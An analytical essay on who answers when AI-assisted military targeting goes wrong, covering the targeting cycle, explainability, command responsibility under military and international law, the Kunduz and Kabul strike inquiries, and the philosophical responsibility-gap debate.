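# Accountability of military officers for AI decisions and its effect on explainability

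## Who answers for military AI, and what an explanation is

Accountability for military AI is the question of who must answer when software helps to choose a target and the choice is wrong. Governments have largely settled the formal side. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) reports that states hold people responsible for legal judgements in war and say this responsibility cannot pass to a machine. In practice, the responsible person is usually an officer. It is still unclear how much the officer must understand about the software to answer for it, and whether the prospect of being held accountable changes how militaries and their suppliers design it.

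Suppose that targeting software marks a building as a rocket store. An officer sees a confidence score of 91 per cent and approves the target. Aircraft destroy the building, which was a bus garage, and kill nine mechanics. When an investigator asks why the officer approved the target, the officer can truthfully answer, "The system gave it 91." But that is hardly a reason if the officer cannot say what the score measured, what evidence went into it or why it should be trusted.

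The garage is invented, but the officer's position is plausible. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the machine had flagged each target. This is a second-hand account of one soldier's experience, but the scale of use is better documented. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that two data systems had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. One was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software with over 50,000 users, which US forces use to combine intelligence and to nominate and rank targets. The strikes were part of the war with Iran, in which a US strike on a school in Minab killed at least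 157 people, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026).

### The steps of a targeting decision

"The officer approved it" summarizes a long procedure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides American targeting into six phases, which overlap and repeat. Dividing the process into seven steps instead makes it easier to see who is responsible for what.

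In the first stage, collection, the commander says which kinds of target matter, and the intelligence staff direct sensors and analysts accordingly. AI is well established here. More than 179 data feeds run into Maven, according to Manson, and vision models pick out vehicles and buildings in the imagery. The kind of error depends on the tool. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that a face-recognition system may produce false matches, while a system that scans intercepted speech may flag a harmless local expression.

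At the nomination stage, analysts build a folder of intelligence on a possible target, and a component commander (the head of the air, land or sea part of the force) nominates the target. Software now does part of this work. Israel's Lavender system, as Wood and colleagues describe it from press interviews with intelligence officers, ranks individuals by a risk score that draws on phone metadata, social media connections and changes of residence. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings. Under the 2018 US doctrine, planners are supposed to receive the nominating staff's analytical reasoning for each nomination, which links the target to the effect the commander wants. This requirement makes no special reference to AI. When software nominates a target, either a person still writes that reasoning or planners receive a score instead.

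The next step is to check the target. Intelligence agencies can vet a target with a high risk of mistaken identity, though vetting is optional, and staff maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. The agencies' answers clarify uncertainty but are not meant "to reduce or share in the risk of a strike", in the words of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so the risk stays with the commander. AI can help at this step as well as hinder. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool, Target Workbench, that scans data for signs of civilians near a target.

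Legal review overlaps with checking. A validation board checks each target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. A military lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision. Staff estimate the harm to civilians, and the commander must weigh it against the military advantage. US doctrine does not let the commander settle that question by numbers alone. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that over-reliance on computational models may displace this judgement. AI is also used for legal advice. Stanley lists real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict among the uses of the department's AI agents, but does not say whether anyone consults them about live targets.

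The commander approves, rejects or amends the target list. Cases with high expected civilian harm go up to the defence secretary or the president, and commanders can delegate some decisions to subordinates. AI affects this step mainly by changing how many targets arrive for approval and how quickly. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, divides a day by the reported thousand strikes of the Iran campaign and gets about 86 seconds per decision. This assumes that decisions are made one at a time. Teams working in parallel would each have longer, so the figure is a better measure of the pressure on the whole organisation than of the time any one officer had.

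To carry out a strike, a unit plans the mission, confirms the target's identity and attacks. Decision aids can track a target until the last moment, and an autonomous weapon can take over selecting the target. Afterwards, staff assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again, increasingly using AI to analyse the imagery.

Sources disagree about how far AI reaches into this sequence. An article in the law journal *JUSTICE* reports the Israeli military's position that it uses such systems only for early intelligence gathering, followed by corroboration and review by legal advisers. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that the same military's systems have become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a military can classify target nomination as intelligence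 work. Responsibility depends on whether later reviewers see independent evidence or only the output of the earlier step. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, describes how a faulty detection can lead planners to assign a false military value to a target, which then shapes the attack. The person at the end of the sequence could not have detected such an error if nobody earlier could have.

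### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Most of the software in those steps is decision support. A decision-support system analyses information and recommends actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It need not contain AI; some classifications include landmines.

Autonomous weapons and software that makes recommendations call for different kinds of understanding because the officer makes the judgement at different times. With an autonomous weapon, the officer judges the legality of an attack before switching the weapon on, and so needs to foresee what it may do across the whole area and period of its operation. With a recommendation, the officer needs to understand why the software produced it while there is still time to reject it. A false recommendation causes harm only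 if a person accepts it and acts on it. Wood and colleagues accordingly treat military AI as more than one problem. For a missile that uses AI to find its target over the last stretch of flight, they see mostly a question of reliability. For software that nominates targets, they add the danger that people will hand over the most serious decision.

The same machine can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages the target itself. Blanchard and Bruun use it to show that configuration and orders matter as much as hardware. They also warn that high speed and automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough) can together effectively turn a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon, with an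 operator who passively approves its recommendations. Most military AI is now used for decision support. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), places current military deployment mainly upstream of the use of force, in planning, targeting and evaluation.

### What the words mean

Accountability is the duty to give reasons for a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is narrower and means exposure to a legal or disciplinary penalty. A pilot who explains a mistaken strike to a board and is cleared has given an account but suffered no penalty. Liability can also extend beyond a person's own acts. Under the rule of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them.

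Explainability, interpretability and traceability are properties of the system and its records. Explainability is the degree to which a system's output can be accounted for in terms its user understands. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself works. A points table with ten entries is interpretable because anyone can redo the sum. A neural network with hundreds of millions of parameters is usually an opaque system, meaning that its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. A vendor can still add a feature that prints a reason, such as "flagged because of night-time truck traffic". This makes the output easier to explain, but the printed reason may not match what the network computed.

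Traceability means keeping records that let others later reconstruct which data, model and people led to a decision. Proposed US rules that a Senate panel approved in 2026 would require records of "target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Even good records may not explain a decision, because a complete log of an opaque system may show only the inputs and the resulting score.

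### One wrong target, four explanations

The bus garage example shows why it matters who is asking. Suppose the software based its score on heat from the roof at night, heavy vehicles coming and going, and a phone that had once been near a known rocket crew.

The operator at the console has a minute or two and needs to know which input raised the score and what would lower it. A description of the network's architecture wouldn't help. If the screen showed that most of the score came from the phone and that the sighting was five weeks old, the operator could ask for fresh imagery.

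A commander has to decide whether the unit should rely on the software, and for which targets. Suppose it nominates 1,000 targets a month and 94 per cent are correct. The commander needs to know where the 60 errors tend to occur, perhaps in industrial districts where workshops look like depots. The operator still cannot tell from this information whether the garage is one of the errors. A score of 91 also does not mean that 91 in 100 such buildings are rocket stores, unless someone has tested the scores against buildings of that kind.

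The legal test concerns what the enemy uses this building for, who else is inside and what the staff did to find out, so weights and error rates are mostly irrelevant to the lawyer. "It resembles known depots" is a correlation, and the lawyer needs facts that would support or defeat the inference that this building is a depot.

The investigator starts work weeks later, has plenty of time, and wants the version of the model, the data as they stood that day, and a record of what the screen displayed and how long the entry was open. With these, the investigator can determine whether the cause was a stale phone record, a badly trained model or an operator who ignored a warning. A vendor could supply all of this and still show the operator only a number with no explanation.

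### Two claims, and what the first depends on

Defenders of the present arrangement rely on two claims that are easy to confuse. The *incentive claim* is that holding officers personally responsible leads militaries to demand, and vendors to build, systems that their users can understand. The *answerability claim* is that officers can meaningfully answer for systems they do not fully understand.

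The incentive claim, stated most plainly in the War on the Rocks essay, is that commanders have every reason to want safeguards in the software because their careers and possibly their liberty are at risk. This is plausible as a claim about motive, but it leaves open whether commanders' concerns affect procurement, and whether the safeguard they want is an explanation or just a lawyer's approval.

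Palantir tells critics that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a report based on Reuters. This reply has some merit, because commanders already bear the risk of intelligence analysts' judgements without being able to see inside an analyst's head. They can, however, call the analyst in and ask questions. An opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target verifies nothing and only ratifies the recommendation. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other conditions, the speed and scale of such systems stay within their users' cognitive capacities.

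The two claims are also in tension, because if an officer can fully answer for an opaque system, the military has less reason to pay for a clearer one.

The incentive claim needs six links to hold:

1. Duty: law or military rules must make an identifiable officer answer for the decision.
2. Incentive: that officer must expect to answer in practice, and must gain more from understanding the system than from some other protection against blame.
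3. Design rule: someone must turn the officer's interest into a requirement that vendors have to meet.
4. Workable method: engineers must have a technique that gives a true and useful account of the system's output.
5. Use in practice: operators must have the time to read the explanation, and must sometimes reject a target because of it.
6. Correction after error: an inquiry must establish what went wrong, and the people who write the requirements must act on it. The US review of a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts saw and what they assumed, as War on the Rocks notes. Software that nominates targets by a route nobody can follow would leave the next review without that material.

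## What military law holds an officer answerable for

An officer who approves a wrong target can face four kinds of proceeding. Prosecutors can charge the officer with a crime, or with failing to control subordinates who committed one. Military law adds offences that have no civilian equivalent, such as dereliction of duty. Superiors can also impose discipline without a trial. How well the officer understood the software can matter in all four, but it bears on a different part of the case in each.

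| Route | Who decides | What the accuser must show | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct criminal responsibility | A court-martial, another national court or the International Criminal Court | The officer committed the crime with the required state of mind, usually intent and knowledge | Prison, for life in the gravest cases |
| Command responsibility | The same courts | Subordinates under the officer's effective control committed a crime, and the officer knew or should have known and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it | Prison |
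| Dereliction of duty (US law) | A court-martial | The officer had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, through neglect or on purpose | For neglect, up to three months' confinement and loss of pay; more if someone dies |
| Administrative discipline | The officer's superiors | A failure of conduct or judgement, with no need to prove a crime | From counselling to a reprimand, loss of command or discharge |

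The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is the usual reference for the criminal rules. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, so their officers would normally face their own military courts.

### Intent, recklessness and honest mistakes

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor normally has to prove both intent and knowledge. Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) apply this to targeting software in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*. They argue that an operator who strikes civilians because the software marked them as fighters did intend the strike, so the dispute is about whether relying on the output was a reasonable mistake of fact.

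In the bus garage example, the officer meant to destroy the building and knew that the bombs would do it, but did not know that it was a garage. Article 32 of the statute excuses a mistake of fact if it removes the mental element of the crime, and does not separately require the mistake to be reasonable. So an officer who sincerely believed the garage was a rocket store did not intend to attack a civilian building, however careless the belief was. Carelessness matters mainly as evidence, because a court may not believe that the officer was so easily convinced.

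Knowing the software's error rate affects an officer's criminal liability less than one might expect. Suppose the software is right 94 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. After 50 approvals, the chance of at least one wrong target is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.94⁵⁰), so a commander who knows the error rate can be nearly certain that the unit will eventually hit a wrong target. But a criminal charge concerns a particular attack, and for each one the officer had good reason to think the target was genuine.

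Recklessness is easier to prove. A reckless officer sees a serious risk that the target is civilian and attacks anyway. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Scharf and Bazzy report that it usually does not satisfy Article 30, but the Red Cross definition quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

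Where recklessness is enough for liability, a better explanation can weaken the officer's defence. If the screen showed that the score rested on a phone sighting five weeks old, the officer went ahead despite seeing the weakness, but if it showed only "91", there was no visible weakness to ignore. Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that fault-based liability would probably encourage developers and operators to avoid learning the details of their systems. Under this part of the law, an officer is safer knowing less, which is a problem for the incentive claim.

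An officer can commit a military offence through ordinary negligence. Under US law, dereliction requires only that the officer had a duty, should have known about it and neglected it. Identifying the duty is harder. If a standing order requires the approving officer to record the evidence behind each nomination, an officer who clicks "accept" on a score with no supporting evidence has broken it. If the order requires only that a human approve each target, the same click satisfies it, and a prosecutor would have to rely on the more general duty to verify targets.

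### The duty to verify

That general duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but supports many of its provisions, as the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller notes in *Command Responsibility* (2021).

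Article 57 requires an officer to verify what the building is, which can be possible without knowing anything about the model. Fresh imagery of buses driving in and out would settle the question, however the software arrived at its score. An officer who has only the score needs to know what it is based on and how often it is wrong for buildings of this kind. The less independent evidence the officer has, the more the legality of the decision depends on an explanation of the output.

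The word "feasible" limits the duty. States generally take it to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. An operator with a minute to decide can therefore say that further checks were impossible. This excuse is weaker for senior staff, because the duty also binds planners, and a headquarters that sets too fast a pace for anyone to check has made the checks impossible itself.

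A breach of Article 57 violates the law of war but does not by itself make the officer a criminal. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that the Geneva Conventions separate war crimes from other violations, which states must still suppress and may deal with through discipline. Superiors will therefore enforce Article 57, the duty that most closely fits AI-assisted targeting, more often than courts will.

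### When the subordinate is a machine

Command responsibility looks more promising, because the commander need not have wanted the crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the doctrine's modern form to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a US military commission sentenced to death over atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. The important words for AI are "should have known". Miller explains that commanders have to seek out information reasonably available to them, and cannot excuse themselves by citing assurances they ought to have recognised as unreliable. This is the closest criminal law comes to requiring that a commander understand a tool. Opacity weakens the requirement, though, because it is hard to show that a commander should have known of a fault that the system's own engineers could not have found.

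Dickinson describes a more basic difficulty raised by the scholars Heather Roff and Rebecca Crootof, who argue that the doctrine presupposes at least one person with a guilty mind, normally the subordinate. An autonomous weapon has no mind in the relevant sense. If it kills civilians through a fault, no subordinate has committed a crime, so the commander has not failed to prevent or punish one.

An operator who approves a strike in the honest belief that the decision-support software's score is right has committed no crime. The commander therefore again has no subordinate's crime to answer for, even though every approval was formally a human decision.

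Jens Ohlin, another legal scholar, has tried to rescue the doctrine. In Dickinson's account, Ohlin bases responsibility on the commander's control over an organisation that does harm, and compares an autonomous system to a bureaucracy whose officials have some discretion. Dickinson replies that effective control over a complex weapon may not exist in practice, and that Ohlin's version still requires recklessness. Scharf and Bazzy would go further and have judges treat the software as a "digital subordinate". Mako (2026), in *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons*, doubts that commanders control such weapons in the way the doctrine assumes, but thinks the doctrine can still apply to a commander who deploys one with serious and foreseeable defects. The doctrine may not be needed in that case, because someone who knowingly fields a defective weapon has made a reckless decision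 of their own.

Liability therefore depends largely on what the commander could foresee. The law professor Chris Jenks, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, imagines a commander who sends out a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one, each of which mistakes a school for a command post. If the commander learns of the errors and sends both aircraft out again, he or she is liable for what follows in either case. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the first error, nobody is criminally liable for it, and Jenks notes that the law already treats human errors this way. But he doubts that commanders can be as well informed as US policy assumes. A weapon might add to its library of targets after lawyers have reviewed it, and its designers will have set its risk tolerance before any commander sees it.

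Miller thinks the unforeseeable error is a small problem because it can happen only once. After the first malfunction the commander has to investigate, and may commit an offence by carrying on regardless. This reasoning works for Miller's comparison, a satellite-guided bomb with a faulty guidance system, but less well for opaque software, whose second error may not look like the first. If a system mistook a bus garage for a rocket store in March and a clinic for a barracks in May, the second error would be foreseeable only if someone could trace both to the same cause, such as stale phone records. Miller accepts a version of this point and concludes that autonomous weapons will probably need AI whose reasons investigators can review. Without it, commanders would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

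### Command responsibility as a measure of control

Miller's main proposal uses the doctrine before anything goes wrong. Diplomats have long argued over "meaningful human control", a standard for how much real influence people must keep over the use of force, which governments define in several ways. US delegates find the phrase ambiguous and prefer "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Miller would define meaningful human control as whatever control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. This comes to three abilities:

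- to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and pass this on to the troops;
- to limit at least where and when it operates;
- to investigate why it did something unexpected.

Miller gives the example of a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes other vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. A commander could still use it lawfully on roads far from towns, when there is little civilian traffic, with roadblocks to keep drivers out. Closer to a town, the commander might have to add no-fire zones around hospitals and religious buildings. If the weapon could not tell tanks from civilian vehicles in the streets, a person would have to supervise it directly.

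Under this standard, a commander can use test results to set the limits without knowing how the weapon recognises a tank. Only the investigation requires an explanation of why the software did what it did. Miller wrote about autonomous weapons, but a commander could apply the same approach to decision support by accepting target nominations only of kinds for which testers have measured the error rate.

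### Does the commander always answer?

In *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), James Kraska of the US Naval War College argues that AI creates no gap in accountability because the commander is directly and individually accountable for every weapon and method the force uses, whether or not it contains AI. The commander answers to military and civilian superiors, who can impose political, institutional and legal sanctions.

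Military accountability has never depended entirely on criminal guilt. Navies relieve captains whose ships run aground, sometimes even when the captain was asleep at the time. An army could likewise relieve a commander whose unit destroyed a bus garage, without a prosecutor having to prove what the commander knew about the AI software involved.

But being responsible is only part of being held to account. Dickinson borrows a test from the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw that divides accountability into six questions: who must answer, to whom, for what, through what process, by what standard, and with what effect. The no-gap view deals well with the first two, and its answer to the third is broad, since the commander answers for everything. It leaves the standard largely unsettled because it does not establish how much a commander ought to have understood about a tool. Superiors control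 the process and the effect, and they may themselves have bought the software and set the pace of the campaign.

The process is usually administrative. In the US Army, according to Dickinson, a commander appoints an uninvolved officer to gather the facts, and refers the case to criminal investigators if there are credible signs of a war crime. Otherwise the commander may do nothing, reprimand or reassign people, or impose non-judicial punishment such as loss of pay. Britain, Canada and Australia have comparable inquiries. Dickinson considers this process especially useful for autonomous weapons because it requires no proof of intent and can change procedures as well as penalise individuals, but concedes that it depends on officials' willingness to use it. The process led to different outcomes after two American strikes that went wrong, neither of which involved AI.

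### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list. According to Dickinson's summary of the investigation, the aircraft had left early, before the crew received the list, and insurgent fire had then misaligned its targeting system. Ground troops confirmed a target they could not see. Senior officials had both the list and the hospital's coordinates, but did not realise they matched.

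The crew believed it was firing on an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away, according to CENTCOM (2016), the US command responsible for the region. The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military did not call this a war crime, a label it said was typically reserved for intentional acts. Under the Red Cross definition, investigators who found no intent would still have had to consider recklessness.

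Sixteen people, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary action. One officer lost a command and had to leave Afghanistan. Others received reprimands, counselling or retraining, and boards reviewed the flight certification of three aircrew. RFE/RL reported that none faced a court-martial. DW's *US military* (2016) reported that the letters of reprimand would effectively end careers, but Bangor Daily News' *Strike on Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan* (2016) said that the effect of such letters depends on their severity.

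### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing killed 13 US troops at Kabul airport, American forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and destroyed it with a drone strike. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led an investigation into the Kabul drone strike that interviewed 29 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) concluded that those involved had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat. It attributed the deaths to errors of execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (interpreting new observations as support for existing beliefs), but found that nobody had violated the law of war. Said described the failure to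 reporters as "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved" (TAG24, *Pentagon finds itself not guilty in Kabul drone strike*).

Said left discipline to the chain of command. The two generals who reviewed the case recommended no discipline, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin endorsed their decision, as Baldor (2021) reported in *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*. The founder of Ahmadi's aid organisation asked how the military could take ten lives and hold no one accountable. Human Rights Watch (2021) described the decision as part of a longer record of the Defense Department failing to respond to civilian harm.

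In both cases people sincerely but wrongly believed they had the right target, yet the military took action against sixteen people over Kunduz and no one over Kabul. One plausible reason is that the Kunduz investigators identified rules that particular people had broken, while the Kabul investigators found mistakes spread across many people and no breach of law. Two cases are limited evidence, and the full Kabul report is classified. Still, an officer who follows every required step and then approves a wrong target nominated by software would be more like those involved in the Kabul strike. Discipline would become more likely if the required steps included checking why the software had nominated the target.

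### The Pentagon's position in 2026

The US government's public answer to concerns about AI targeting resembles Kraska's. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as telling the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that operators and their superiors, not the software, must answer for whether the military uses AI lawfully.

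That formula covers everyone from the person at the console to the head of a regional command, but does not divide the responsibility among them. The legal experts whom Lyngaas interviewed said that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the targeting process they may use AI. They also said it is unclear when, and how often, a person must be involved as the pace rises. Directive 3000.09 does not settle what counts as an "appropriate" level of human judgement.

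Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that after a mistaken strike, an investigator would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and, by extension, on the output of any AI system involved. This is probably the most workable standard available. It requires the officer to have a better reason for trusting the output than an untested score, but not to understand the model's inner workings.

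*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation of the Minab school strike described overreliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside outdated intelligence and compressed planning. In late September 2026, nearly seven months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its report and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (Hindustan Times) reports that a UN-backed mission had by then found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. To convict an individual officer, a prosecutor would still have to prove what that officer knew.

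## Whether an officer can fairly answer for an opaque system

A military can punish an officer for approving a wrong target even if the officer had no means of understanding the software that nominated it. For two decades, philosophers have discussed the fairness of such punishment under the term "responsibility gap", which means a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed because nobody had enough control or knowledge.

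### The argument in steps

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts with ordinary objects. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Users learn what a device will do from its instructions, whether written or merely understood, and this transfers control of the device from the manufacturer to the user.

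Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The makers of a neural network can test its outputs but cannot look inside to see what it has or hasn't learned.

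Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the problem to war. In his example, an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned the buyers of this risk, and in any case could not foresee every choice of a machine that learns. The commanding officer sent the weapon out but did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Together, Matthias and Sparrow supply an argument with seven steps:

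1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Nobody can fully inspect a learning system or predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. So when such a system causes a wrongful death, there may be no programmer, operator or commander who had the necessary knowledge and control.
4. Nobody can meaningfully blame or punish the machine.
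5. So for some of these deaths there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.
6. It is wrong to fight with means that typically cause deaths for which nobody can fairly take the blame.
7. So it is wrong to use such systems in war.

Matthias stops at step 5. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines and will have to change its laws and moral practices. Sparrow adds the last two steps because, he argues, an enemy's life deserves at least this much respect. He writes that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

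Sparrow's argument needs some adjustment to fit decision-support software. He had in mind a weapon that chooses its own targets for its own reasons, and Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that no military robot of the time came close to this. Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack avoids the problem for a while, but he adds that a version of it returns when a pilot depends on AI to tell friend from foe. In the bus garage example, the officer had control in one sense, since the screen had a "reject" button, but lacked knowledge. For software that makes recommendations, the argument therefore depends mostly on the knowledge half of premise 1, and a good explanation could in principle supply the missing knowledge. An explanation that arrives after an autonomous weapon has fired cannot restore control in the same way.

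Himmelreich (2019) denies premise 3 of Sparrow's argument and claims that commanders do not lack control over autonomous weapons in the way the premise assumes. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes premise 4. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's whole conception of such weapons is incoherent. Three other replies concern officers more directly.

### Accepting the blame in advance

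Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that it is unfair simply to assign blame to a commander. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a president or general publicly agrees beforehand to take the blame and punishment for whatever the machines do. A ship's captain already accepts something similar as part of the job. Champagne and Tonkens are in effect denying premise 1, because they accept consent in place of knowledge and control. They also expect the arrangement to improve decisions about deployment, because a leader who is uneasy about what the machines might do will refuse to agree. If no leader will agree, they think nobody should deploy the machines.

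Consent can make it fair to impose a penalty. A mother who guarantees her son's loan owes the bank the money if he stops paying, but nobody would blame her for the default. Similarly, a general who agreed in advance to answer for whatever the system did could fairly lose the post after the garage strike and still be unable to tell the mechanics' families why anyone thought the building was a rocket store. The families would learn who was responsible but not the reasons for the strike, and Sparrow thinks they are owed both.

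The consent must also be informed and unforced, as Champagne and Tonkens insist. To give informed consent, the signer needs some idea of how often and how badly the system fails. Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023) describes a related proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, the "moral gambit", in which the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon knowingly accept moral responsibility for effects that they cannot predict. Taddeo and Blanchard would allow this only for non-lethal systems, and only if the systems are interpretable, the decision-makers understand them and auditors check the process. An officer can therefore fairly accept responsibility in advance only with a good deal of understanding of the system.

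The blank check suits a defence minister far better than the person at the console, because consent to it must be voluntary. A lieutenant whom the army posts to a targeting cell has not freely agreed to answer for its software. On Champagne and Tonkens's terms, someone who signs under pressure is not liable, and whoever applied the pressure arguably is. They suggest that soldiers could formally record their unwillingness. That might help at an inquiry, but a lieutenant who expects to lose a promotion by objecting will probably not do so.

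Chomanski doubts that armed forces would honour such promises, citing the lack of any punishment after the Kabul strike. If they did honour them, he worries that officers might leave a system unused when it could have saved lives, because officials tend to be blamed for harm they cause but not for harm they fail to prevent. He gives the example of a supervisor at the US drug regulator who agreed that the evidence for a new insulin was compelling but refused to approve it after only four months' review, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

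### Choosing to rely on what one does not understand

A second reply, which denies premise 3, is that an officer who relies on an opaque system has chosen to risk other people's lives and can be blamed for that choice. The officer may not have known why the software scored the garage at 91, but knew that nobody present could explain the score and went ahead anyway. Sparrow concedes the point for weapons that are merely unpredictable. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land off target, and answers for them. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence studies centre, applies similar reasoning to institutions and attributes any accountability gap to their deliberate or negligent choices rather than to the technology.

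This seems right about careless use. If a commander takes software trained on desert imagery and uses it in a city without asking whether anyone has tested it there, ignorance is no excuse, because the commander could have found out by asking.

The argument that officers are answerable because they chose to use an opaque system is less convincing when the choice was reasonable. If tests show that the software makes fewer mistakes than the analysts it assists, a commander may be right to use it, even though it will still sometimes wrongly nominate a garage as a target. The commander would then have made no culpable decision. If the decision was culpable, the officer is to blame for taking the risk, and took the same risk on all the days when nothing went wrong.

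The second reply also assumes that the officer had a choice. In practice the ministry buys the software, headquarters sets the pace and the lieutenant finds the program already installed. For Matthias, responsibility depends on being able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. The lieutenant can approve what the software nominates, reject all of it and probably lose the post, or investigate every nomination and fall hours behind. Rejecting one doubtful target is usually a real option, so it is fair to blame the lieutenant for ignoring a warning on the screen. But the second reply requires the power to refuse the tool itself, which is much greater than the power to reject one target.

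### Answering for other minds

Most people think it fair that commanders answer for what their sergeants do, even though commanders cannot directly observe a sergeant's thinking either. Matthias himself writes in a footnote that humans invented introductions, examinations and psychological tests because they have to infer what other people know from how they behave, just as engineers do with a neural network. If supervising a capable subordinate is enough to make a commander answerable, premise 1 requires too much knowledge.

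Some evidence suggests that the public would hold a commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) reviews an experiment in which Markus Kneer and Markus Christen put Sparrow's scenario to people in Japan, Germany and the United States. Japanese participants judged a commander who sent out an autonomous weapon to be as responsible as one who sent a human pilot, while German and American participants judged the first commander more responsible. In all three countries, participants judged the commander of the machine less responsible than the human pilot, so the pilot's share of the blame did not pass to the commander in full. The experiment measured how people assign blame, which they can do unfairly, but it is evidence against the idea that ordinary moral judgement cannot hold a commander responsible for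 a machine.

An opaque system differs from a sergeant because a commander can question a sergeant, as with an intelligence analyst, and send the sergeant back for another look. Although people misremember and make up reasons, officers have a lifetime's practice in judging human answers and know roughly which mistakes a tired sergeant makes. The reasons that software prints are comparable to a sergeant's answers only if they match what the model computed.

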